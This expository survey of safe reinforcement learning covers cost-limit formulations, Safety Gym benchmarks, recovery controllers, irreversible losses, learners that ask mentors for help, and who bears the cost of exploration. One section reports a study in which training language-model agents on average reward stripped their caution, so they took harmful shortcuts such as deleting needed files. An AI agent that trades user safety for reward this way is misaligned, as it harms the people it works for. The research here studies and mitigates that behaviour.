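The robot in the example has 4 collisions every third day and still meets its limit, because the limit applies to the average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to write a limit. They explain that limiting the average is popular because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so an algorithm can add the two using a multiplier.

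Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise limits on average harm for treating rare severe harm like frequent mild harm. Suppose one robot causes two bruises every day, each counted as 1 unit of harm. Another hurts nobody on 499 days out of 500 and kills someone on the other, which counts as 1,000 units. Both average 2 units a day. The table shows how different limits would apply to these two robots and what else each allows.

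| Limit on | Example | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The average | Average cost of at most 2 a day | Both robots |
| The probability of exceeding a total | At most a 1% chance that a day's cost exceeds 10 | Both robots, and the second would still pass if it killed a hundred people on its bad day |
| The worst cases | Average cost of at most 10 over the worst 1% of days | The first robot. The second fails with an average of 200, but would pass if it killed someone only once in 10,000 days |
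| Every single state | Expected cost of at most 0.001 for the action chosen in any situation | Small risks that recur: up to one bruise per 1,000 steps on average |
| Every step, with certainty | No step ever has a cost above 0 | No counted harm, provided that the designers' model of the world is right |

Under an average limit, a robot can drive dangerously past a school and make up for it by driving very carefully past offices. A limit on every state prevents this and protects the people at the school, but it doesn't control how many small risks one person faces in a year.

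Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limits on average harm and on the probability of harm are related but not equivalent. The chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the average number of collisions, so designers can keep the chance below 1% by keeping the average below 0.01. However, this also rules out some policies that meet the limit on probability. For example, a robot with a 0.5% daily chance of a ten-collision pile-up meets that limit, but its average of 0.05 collisions a day is five times too high.

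The period and the number of machines that a limit covers matter too. A 1% chance of a collision each day becomes a 97% chance of at least one in a year. A limit of 2 collisions per robot per day allows 2,000 a day in a fleet of a thousand.

According to *Saute RL* (2022), a limit that must hold with probability 1 is much stronger than limits on the average or the worst cases. But very strict limits are hard to learn under. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, report that when the limit for a whole episode is close to zero, learners often either stop improving or break it. An episode can contain thousands of steps, so it is hard to tell which action caused the harm. A separate limit on each step can take effect too late. If a racing car needs 20 steps to avoid an obstacle, forbidding the crash itself doesn't help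 when the car is only 5 steps away. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the expected future cost at every state, so the car can learn to brake early.

Eckel and colleagues propose a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. In their example, two paths through a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but one has 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other never has more than 3. They consider the longer violation more harmful, which makes sense for a car that stays above the speed limit. But a fatal collision can take a single step, so their measure doesn't solve the severity problem they identified.

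### Safety Gym

In November 2019 Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for comparing methods that learn under a limit on harm. A simple robot that slides, rolls on wheels or walks on four legs has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The program rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so that the robot can't memorise a safe route. In 18 of the environments, each step with an unsafe contact or position adds 1 to the episode's total. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average total of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

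Ray and colleagues also proposed the *cost rate*, which divides all the costs of a training run by its number of steps. Earlier researchers had not agreed on a single measure of harm during training. Some compared learning curves, and others counted unsafe events. The cost rate includes all the counted harm done on the way to the final policy, although Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with wild swings can have the same rate as a steady one. A robot that exactly met the limit throughout would have a rate of 0.025, or 250,000 unsafe steps over a typical run of 10 million.

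The table gives their results, averaged over the 18 environments and scaled so that PPO, a standard learning method that ignored the costs, scores 1.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO (another standard method) with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

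The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every update, kept more of the reward but failed to meet the limit in almost every environment. The four-legged robot was the hardest case. It learned to walk and reach its goals without a limit, but under the Lagrangian methods it earned at most about 5% of PPO's reward. Ray and colleagues point out that methods of this type, which have neither a memory of past experience nor a model of the world, must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

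### Starting from a safe policy

A machine can avoid many harmful experiences if it starts with a policy that people already know to be safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that uses such a policy as its baseline. The baseline can be slow or clumsy as long as it is cautious, and it can come from a simulator or from old records.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the machine takes the new action and then follows the baseline. If the total is below the limit, the machine takes the action. Otherwise the baseline takes over. For example, if the limit is 2 and the harm so far is 1.2, the machine can take an action with an estimated remaining harm of 0.5, but not one with 0.9. SOOPER makes these estimates with several learned models of the world and,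 like *SPiDR*, adds a penalty where their predictions differ. As data accumulate, the predictions differ less and the baseline takes over less often.

The machine practises riskier behaviour inside the learned model. Each simulated episode ends when the baseline would take over, and the machine receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from then on. This encourages it to find a route that is better than the baseline's and safe enough that the baseline doesn't take over.

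Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the baseline is safe under every model of the world that fits the machine's initial knowledge, that the world changes smoothly at a known maximum rate, and that the machine doesn't underestimate its own uncertainty. In tests on five simulated tasks with changed physics, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car stayed within the limit throughout all five repetitions, and after training it earned roughly twice the baseline's reward. The car test is much stronger evidence than simulation alone, but the guarantee covers only average cost, and the researchers leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

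Mestres and colleagues do limit the probability of a collision. At each update, their method chooses the policy change closest to the one that would improve performance fastest, among those that keep the policy within or near the limit. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability the chance of a collision never exceeds the limit by more than a bounded amount during training. The bound depends on systematic errors in the estimates and on sampling error, which shrinks with more trial runs. For a sampling error of one percentage point and a 0.1% chance of a bad estimate per update, their formula requires at least 166,000 runs before each update, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a street. They trained policies in simulation and then used them successfully on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although the version of the method they used did not meet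 all the assumptions of the proof.

### Recovery controllers

Another approach lets the learner get into trouble but hands control to a separate *recovery controller* before the trouble becomes serious. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) applies this to simulated walking robots. The designers define a safe region around an upright posture. When the robot leaves this region, the recovery controller takes over and tries to bring it back.

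The robot's records now mix the actions of two controllers, and the learner will learn the wrong lessons if it treats the recovery controller's actions as its own. SafeExplorer leaves those actions out of the main policy update but keeps their consequences, so the learner still learns which moves led to a rescue or a fall. It also trains the learner to imitate the recovery controller, but only when the rescue succeeded.

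Daneshmand and colleagues counted every fall during training and averaged the totals over ten runs. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running figure, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO, with a limit on falls | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
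| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

On the three robots, PPO had 255, 43 and 21 times as many falls as SafeExplorer, which also earned the highest reward of the three protected methods on each robot. The methods with a limit on falls did well on HalfCheetah, where falling is easy to avoid, but on the harder robots they had up to 19 times as many falls as the limit allowed. On Go1, CPO ended with 0.96 falls per episode against a limit of 0.05, and had more falls in total than the method with no limit.

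But the robots also fell while the recovery controller was learning. When Daneshmand and colleagues add all of those falls to the count for a single training run, the reductions shrink to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 times. For Ant, this implies roughly 18,000 falls before the main training began. If the controller can learn in a simulator and then work on a real robot, those falls do no damage and the larger ratios apply. If it has to learn on the real machine, about half of the reduction on Ant and a third of the reduction on Go1 disappear. All of these experiments took place in simulation, so they don't show which case applies.

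A bad recovery controller can be worse than none. On a fourth robot, controllers that failed a quality threshold led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often a controller succeeds before relying on it.

A person can also override a learner's unsafe actions, much like Wiener's driver with a handle, and Ray and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which people did so. This can stop harm that nobody managed to write into a cost function, but only if the person recognises the danger in time. Recognising it in time is easier with a slow warehouse robot than with a car that makes ten decisions a second. The supervision also takes hours of attention, and a learner that treats the overridden actions as its own will learn the wrong lessons here too. The next section covers proofs about learners that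 decide when to ask a mentor.

### How training on average reward can remove caution

AI agents that use software tools can do harm while carrying out an innocent request. An agent asked to free up disk space, for example, may delete files the user still needs. Checking first usually prevents this, but it takes extra steps. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied how training an agent to maximise average reward affects its caution.

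Suppose acting directly does harm one time in ten, and the machine receives a reward of −1 when it does harm and 1 when it doesn't. Checking first always gives a reward of 0.7. Training favours acting directly, which has a higher average reward of 0.8, because harm is too rare to outweigh the extra reward of 0.3 in every other episode.

Dong and colleagues tested this on three small open language models with SafeTask, a set of 1,295 tasks with a hidden hazard in about 12% of episodes. They trained the agents with GRPO, a common method that makes several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried GRPO with a limit on harm and a Lagrange multiplier. The table shows how often the agents caused harm when the hazard was present.

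| Model | Before training | Average reward (GRPO) | GRPO with a harm limit | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |

Before training, the agents occasionally checked first, but training on average reward removed nearly all of this caution. The effect was larger on a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, where harm rose from 31–51% to 86–99%. Multiplying the penalties by eight didn't help much, and on SafeTask harm stayed above 94% for all three models.

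Larger penalties failed partly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts so that their spread is always the same. If 31 attempts earn the same reward and one does harm, the harmful attempt's rescaled score is about −5.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. Training on groups in which nothing went wrong still reinforces the shortcut. Without rescaling, a larger penalty could have worked. In the invented example, raising the penalty for harm from 1 to 3 lowers the average for acting directly to 0.6, which makes checking the better choice.

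TAP, short for tail-aware post-training, changes how the algorithm combines good and bad outcomes. It replaces the average with

(1/β) × log E[e^(βr)], with β = −2,

which gives much more weight to the lowest rewards. In the example, checking still scores 0.7, while acting directly drops to 0.075. TAP also rescales rewards within each group, but it applies the exponential weighting afterwards, so its aversion to risk doesn't fade as the attempts become more alike. The agents did not become safer by refusing to work. On SafeTask they still completed at least 94% of the tasks in which no hazard was present.

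Dong and colleagues kept only SafeTask tasks in which acting directly earned more on average than the best safe approach. The agents trained with GRPO therefore learned what the reward favoured, and a larger penalty for harm or a smaller one for checking might have led to different behaviour. Most of the results also come from a single training run, and training lasted only 20 or 40 steps, which may have been too few for the Lagrange multiplier to take full effect. Still, developers who reward agents for speed create the same incentive whenever they underestimate a rare harm. TAP reduced the problem, but its agents still did harm in 57% to 82% of the SafeTask episodes with a hazard.

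## Losses that cannot be undone

Most guarantees in learning theory assume that a learner can recover from any mistake, such as deleting a file that has a backup or showing a dull headline on a website. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes the forms this assumption takes. In bandit problems, researchers usually assume that rewards stay within fixed bounds. If no mistake loses more than one point, a learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds loses at most 0.001 points per round on average, however badly it started. When actions change the situation, bounded rewards aren't enough, because one wrong move can leave the learner permanently in a bad state. Researchers then assume either that the world returns to its starting point after each episode, as in a video game, or that the learner can get from any state to any other.

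The last assumption is often called *ergodicity*. Cohen, Catt and Hutter write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that in an ergodic world "there is no such thing as real danger". The word has a related meaning in statistics, where a process is ergodic if the average over many separate runs equals the average over one long run. The two can differ when robots face a 1% daily risk of destruction. On average, 99 of 100 robots survive a given day, but a single robot has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 days. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that rewards in safe reinforcement learning are often non-ergodic.

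The assumption can also fail for software agents. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) proposes a measure of how well AI agents recover from failed uses of their tools. The measure works only if a correction leaves nothing behind that affects later attempts. The paper describes this condition as unrealistic for agents that run on their own for days or weeks, because they build up memory and stored results, and each correction changes the starting point for the next task.

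### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong when a learner cannot recover from a mistake. The learner faces two untried actions. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0, and neither can be undone. The learner has no information about which is which.

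Let q be the probability that the learner picks the left action. If Heaven is on the right, its expected regret over T rounds is q × (T − 1). If Heaven is on the left, it is (1 − q) × (T − 1). Whatever q is, one of these is at least half of T − 1. So in one of the two worlds, the learner's expected regret is at least about 500 points over 1,000 rounds, or 500,000 over a million, and the average per round doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows.

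Liaw and Plaut describe a version in which one action has unlimited positive reward and the other unlimited negative reward. The learner could switch after a wrong try, but that one try may already have lost it more than it can ever regain, so again it can do no better than guess. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) proves a related result for resource allocation: if the learner cannot reach some of the states that the best plan relies on, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to zero.

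People seldom face two buttons they know nothing about, but the problem shows that a learner needs something besides its own trials, such as prior knowledge, a safe option or someone to ask. The prior knowledge must also be of the right kind. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain its goal. It proves that a planner that knows only the average result of each action cannot avoid such outcomes. For example, if a gust is equally likely to blow a robot off either side of a narrow ridge, the robot's average predicted position is safely on top of the ridge.

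### Why an agent that must become optimal has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues considered a weaker standard than low regret. Low regret requires a learner to do about as well as was possible from the start, while an *asymptotically optimal* agent only has to do, eventually, as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap meets this standard. For example, a robot at the bottom of a lake, where every action earns nothing, is behaving optimally because it can do no better. Plaut and colleagues reject such standards for high-stakes uses because a learner that goes to Hell can still satisfy them.

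Cohen and colleagues proved that even this lenient standard is dangerous when an agent is certain to meet it in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

Suppose the agent presses the button ten times, gains nothing and never presses it again. A computer could simulate another world that matches the agent's whole experience so far, but in which the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's guarantee covers that world too, but the agent would never make the eleventh press there, so it would stay below the optimum forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after a million presses, and to any computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent therefore has to keep trying everything forever.

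Suppose one of these courses of action has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving N tries is at most 0.999^N, which is about 37% after 1,000 tries, less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000, and approaches zero as N grows. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction becomes impossible, for instance because somebody has locked it away from everything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues call this *incapacitation* because, in their view, an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act.

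The proof applies to any event, including the death of a bystander as well as the agent's own destruction. The event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable chance of causing it.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings rewards that stay close to the maximum forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption *No Heaven*. Without it, the agent might already be earning nearly the maximum, and the imagined eleventh press would offer nothing better. They add that the result still holds without the assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. One of these uses Thompson sampling and is optimal only on average over time, and for agents of that type the conclusion is slightly weaker, because chances to cause the event may continue but become rare.

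One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An agent that maximises expected reward can stop exploring for a similar reason. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another either gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The second action is worth trying once at the start. But if it still gives 0 in round 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and one more try would lower the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to less than 0.46. The agent therefore does better to stop trying the second action, even though that action may be the better one.

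The theorem is weak evidence about the danger from any particular robot, because no real machine has a guarantee that covers every computable environment, and because the theorem does not limit when the disaster happens, which might be long after the machine has been scrapped. It does show that designers cannot require a machine to find the best behaviour in every such environment and also expect it never to cause a disaster that remains within its power.

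### Learning when to do nothing

Liaw and Plaut give the learner a safe option. In each round it sees an input, such as a description of a patient, and either *commits*, following a policy it already has, or *abstains*, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The most familiar input is at the origin, where committing is beneficial. The reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so large losses are possible only far from the origin. A learner that abstains doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

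Their first impossibility result concerns learners that always commit in the first round, much as many bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once. Let the reward for committing be 1 − L × distance. Since abstaining would have earned 0, the learner's regret in the first round is at least L × distance − 1, and its expected regret is at least

L × (average distance) − 1.

For some distributions of inputs, the average distance is infinite. For example, if the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the average. The expected regret is then infinite too, and later rounds can't cancel it because regret in a round is never negative. The proof still works with small changes if the learner first waits for a fixed number of rounds. No real accident does infinite harm, but the result shows how the expected harm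 from careless trying can depend mostly on inputs so rare that a short test would probably miss them.

The second result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose every input lies at distance T, where T is also the number of rounds. In one world committing always earns 1, and in another it always earns 1 − LT. A learner that never commits loses T points in the first world, while a learner that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the second. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the losses are 1,000 and 999. This is the same problem as in Heaven or Hell, and the safe option doesn't help because there are no familiar inputs to learn from.

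For less extreme cases Liaw and Plaut propose a cautious algorithm. It draws a ball around the origin with radius ln T, about 14 for a million rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cubes and records the average result of committing in each one. It stops committing in a cube for good when

average result + margin for chance + margin for differences within the cube < 0.

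Until then it treats the cube as safe. This risk is acceptable because a mistake inside the ball causes a loss of at most about L × ln T.

If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most on the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that an input lies outside the ball),

where n is the number of dimensions, meaning the number of measurements that describe an input, and the formula omits factors that do not depend on T. Both terms grow more slowly than T, so average regret falls to zero.

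When there are many dimensions, the first factor divided by T falls extremely slowly. After a million rounds it is 1% for one dimension, 32% for ten and 87% for a hundred. Even in one dimension, the logarithms multiply the bound by 191, which pushes it above T unless the omitted factors are small. A bound above T is uninformative, because even a learner that always abstains never has regret above T. The theorem shows that cautious learning works eventually, but it guarantees little for a robot whose camera produces millions of measurements per image.

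The model also has a weakness, which Liaw and Plaut acknowledge. Whether an error is irreparable depends on the number of rounds, because any loss can be absorbed over enough of them. A death that counts as a loss of a million points is ruinous over 1,000 rounds but negligible over a trillion. The algorithm's ball grows with the horizon, so a designer who plans for more rounds allows worse mistakes. Abstaining also has to be safe. That may be true for software that recommends treatments to a doctor, but a car in the fast lane cannot simply do nothing.

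### Asking a mentor

A learner can also find out about dangerous actions by asking a mentor instead of trying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An average would not show how small risks build up over many rounds, as they do with the red button.

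Regret here is the mentor's product minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only that the average per round do so. The total can shrink over a longer period because the learner knows the number of rounds in advance and can be more careful from the start when there are more of them. People in real life see only whether a catastrophe happened, so the learner never sees the probabilities and learns entirely from the mentor's answers.

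To reuse an answer, the learner has to apply it in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance d adds at most L × d to the chance of catastrophe. They call this assumption *local generalization*.

Plaut and colleagues prove that under this assumption, a learner whose rate of asking its mentor falls to zero is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. In an example of their construction with invented numbers, a line is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and one of two actions is right in each, with no pattern from one section to the next. With L = 1, a wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But a learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds gets no information about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It takes roughly 450,000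 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that isn't too complicated. The conditions use the VC and Littlestone dimensions, two standard measures of how many patterns a class of rules can produce. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, and the learner checks these predictions by occasionally asking the mentor at random. Before acting on a prediction, the learner finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is further than a threshold ε from the current one, the learner asks the mentor what to do.

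In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues show that the total added risk is then at most

L × ε × (expected number of wrong predictions),

while the number of questions about unfamiliar situations is on the order of 1/ε^n. Halving ε halves the bound on the risk, but it multiplies the bound on these questions by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. With a suitable ε, both the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the learner asks fall to zero as the horizon grows. High dimensions again make this slow. Without constants, the bound on the share of rounds with a question is about 3% over a million rounds in one dimension and 53% in ten.

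The same paper extends the result to learners that pursue reward as well as safety, in a world with no resets. Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with a mentor that starts from the same place and acts independently. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1, so this measure counts the reward a learner loses by being in a trap. They prove that the regret is at most the bound on total added risk multiplied by T + 1. A wrong step can lose the learner up to one point in each remaining round, so the learner does well only if the total risk of such steps is very small.

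Cohen and colleagues tested an agent called Mentee, which asks a mentor what to do more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee asked the mentor in about 6.7% of steps and earned more points than the mentor did. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

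### When the mentor is absent or wrong

If a mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a learner with zero regret has the same 10% chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want high-stakes uses to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Even a good mentor can't help a learner that doesn't notice when it needs help. The proofs assume that the learner measures distances between situations perfectly, but the 2025 paper acknowledges that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

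Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a human mentor might never stumble into a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins one. In such cases, it is safer for the machine to ask the mentor "What would you do?" than "May I do this?"

Cohen and Hutter's own agent is designed for harms that nobody has thought to write down. It keeps a set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It hands the decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event within a chosen class, designers can set the agent's level of pessimism so that,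 with probability as close to 1 as they like, the event never happens unless the mentor causes it first.

Cost limits protect people only from the harms that designers remember to count. A guarantee that an agent is unlikely to cause a new kind of event before its mentor does can also cover harms the designers forgot. But the agent needs far more computation than any real machine can perform. The guarantee also lapses once an event has a precedent, so if the mentor has caused one kind of accident, it no longer covers accidents of that kind. And it applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent would also be unlikely to produce the first cure for a disease unless its mentor did so first.

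Without a mentor, a learner might still learn from minor harm. Plaut and colleagues mention that someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards, although their model doesn't include this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, whose parents try to make most mistakes survivable: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Learning this way requires a small harm that resembles the large one and somebody who can already tell them apart. Wiener's example of nuclear war has neither. A later section discusses trial and error when one failure could end all further trials.

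### The value of keeping options open

A simpler rule, forbidding a machine to do anything it cannot undo, would, taken literally, forbid everything, including waiting. "All losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear", writes Sunstein (2008) in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a delayed oil project loses five years of production for good.

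Many irreversible acts are good, such as removing a burst appendix. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the milder example of stirring cream into coffee. It calls an environment *irrecoverable* only if it has separate parts that a learner can't move between freely and the best long-run reward differs from one part to another. Stirring in the cream doesn't make an environment irrecoverable by this definition, but the possibility of falling off a cliff does. However, to apply the definition, a learner must already have information about the reward possible in parts it hasn't reached, which is often what it is exploring to find out.

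Economists have a way to weigh irreversible acts without forbidding them. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Suppose that a forest would be worth 100 if cleared for farmland. If it is kept, there is a 0.4 probability that its plants contain valuable medicines, which would make it worth 200. Otherwise it is worth 20. The expected value of keeping it is 92, so an owner who has to decide today clears it. But if a year of research will settle the question, the owner can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 200 and clear it if it isn't. The expected value of waiting is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140, which is 40 more than the value of clearing the forest today. This difference is called the *quasi-option value*, and the owner should wait only if the year's delay costs less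 than that.

Arrow and Fisher, in a passage that appears in Fisher and Hanemann (1985), write that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". *Quasi-Option Value*, the 1985 paper, defends the argument for waiting before an irreversible act against a critic, but concedes an exception important for exploration. The argument assumes that information arrives without the act. If only the act can provide the information, the case for doing some of it becomes stronger, as with drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea. How much to do depends on how quickly the information comes. If the first few wells answer most of the question, there is no reason to build a whole oil field in order to learn.

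For a machine that could kill someone, this favours delay for as long as the machine can still learn something useful from simulators, old records or a mentor. Once it can learn only from real trials, this favours the smallest trial that would answer the question. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay has no benefit if it cannot reduce ignorance, and that either choice can cause irreversible losses, as when patients die because doctors stopped trying the better drug.

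Option value is what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice open, and Sunstein argues that it captures only part of what people mean by irreversible harm. When a species dies out, people lose something different in kind from money or flexibility, even if they don't consider it infinitely valuable. The same is true when a person dies. When a trial kills someone, most of the lost options are the victim's, so a company that counts only its own options won't wait long enough.

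## Who bears the cost of exploration

Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that when each decision concerns a different person, as in lending, parole and drug trials, exploration sacrifices that person's well-being for the possible benefit of later ones. They ask when one part of the population bears too much of this burden. They also ask how much learning slows down if designers rule out any action they believe to be worse for the person it affects, and whether doing so itself leads to unfairness.

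The *burden of exploration* on a person or group is the share of the harm and lost benefit of exploration that falls on them. Total regret doesn't show how this burden is distributed. In the earlier example with 50 patients on each treatment, the regret was about 13 deaths, 10 of them among the 100 people in the test. The total is the same whether those 100 people come from every hospital in the city or from a single public ward. In the second case, one tenth of the patients, all from the same ward, suffer about three quarters of the extra deaths.

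### When a majority makes a minority worse off

A small group can lose by sharing data with a large one. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A route planner sends drivers to the same destination over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the other 5% can reach either.

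Suppose there are 10,000 drivers, and the chance of arriving on time is 50% over the top bridge and 49% over the bottom one. About 9,500 drivers have to use the top bridge, 475 have to use the bottom one, and 25 can use either. The planner follows the upper confidence bound method, so it adds a bonus for uncertainty to each bridge's record, and the bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of trips. With the smallest bonus that the paper's theorem covers, the final bonus is about 0.06 for the top bridge and 0.27 for the bottom one. The difference between the bonuses is far larger than the 0.01 difference in the chance of arriving on time, so the planner sends nearly all of the 25 drivers who can use either bridge over the worse one.

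If only the minority used the planner, the bottom bridge would have about the same bonus as before. But the top bridge, with at most 25 trips, would have a bonus of at least 1.2, so the planner would send the 25 drivers over it. Pooling the groups gives the planner hundreds of times as much data about the top bridge, but leaves the minority, the only drivers who can choose between bridges, worse off.

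If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps instead. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can match the better result in both cases, or even stay close to it as the number of drivers grows. They set the gap between the bridges at 1/√T, which is too small to tell the two cases apart reliably from T trips.

For the same reason, the harm in this example is small. The 25 drivers together lose 0.25 on-time arrivals. With a million drivers, the gap shrinks to 0.1 percentage points, and the 2,500 who have a choice lose 2.5 on-time arrivals. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example somewhat pathological because the gap depends on the horizon. They show that if the gap stays fixed as the horizon grows without limit, the majority's presence can only help the minority, but this result doesn't help people who use the system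 only in its early days.

### Dividing what groups save by sharing

Baek and Farias study a more persistent inequality. Two groups of equal size, A and B, can both use option 1. Group A can also use option 2, and group B can also use option 3. Options 1, 2 and 3 have average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. Option 1 is the worst choice for everyone, but the learner has to try it often enough to find that out. Each try loses a member of A 0.5 on average and a member of B 0.7, so the total loss is lowest if the learner tries option 1 only on members of A.

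The table gives the long-run regret their formulas imply when rewards have a variance of 1 around their averages. Each figure is a multiple of ln T.

| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Least total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

An ordinary upper confidence bound algorithm produces the second row without any instruction to favour B. The optimistic score of option 1 rises slowly while nobody tries it. When the score passes 0.5, the algorithm gives option 1 to a member of A, and the new result lowers the score again. The score therefore rarely reaches 0.7, the level at which a member of B would have to try the option.

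Baek and Farias prove that this happens generally in such problems. Under any policy that minimizes long-run regret, sharing data does not reduce regret for the group whose best option is worst. In medicine, this would mean experimenting on the patients with the poorest existing care, because they have the least to lose. One argument for such a policy is that moving all the trials to B would raise the total from 4 to 5.6. Group A is also no worse off than it would be alone, unlike the drivers with a choice of bridges, but B gets all the benefit of A's trials and gives A nothing in return.

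To divide the savings, Baek and Farias use a rule that the American mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining. A group's saving is the regret it would have had alone minus the regret it has when the groups share data. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises

log(saving of A) + log(saving of B).

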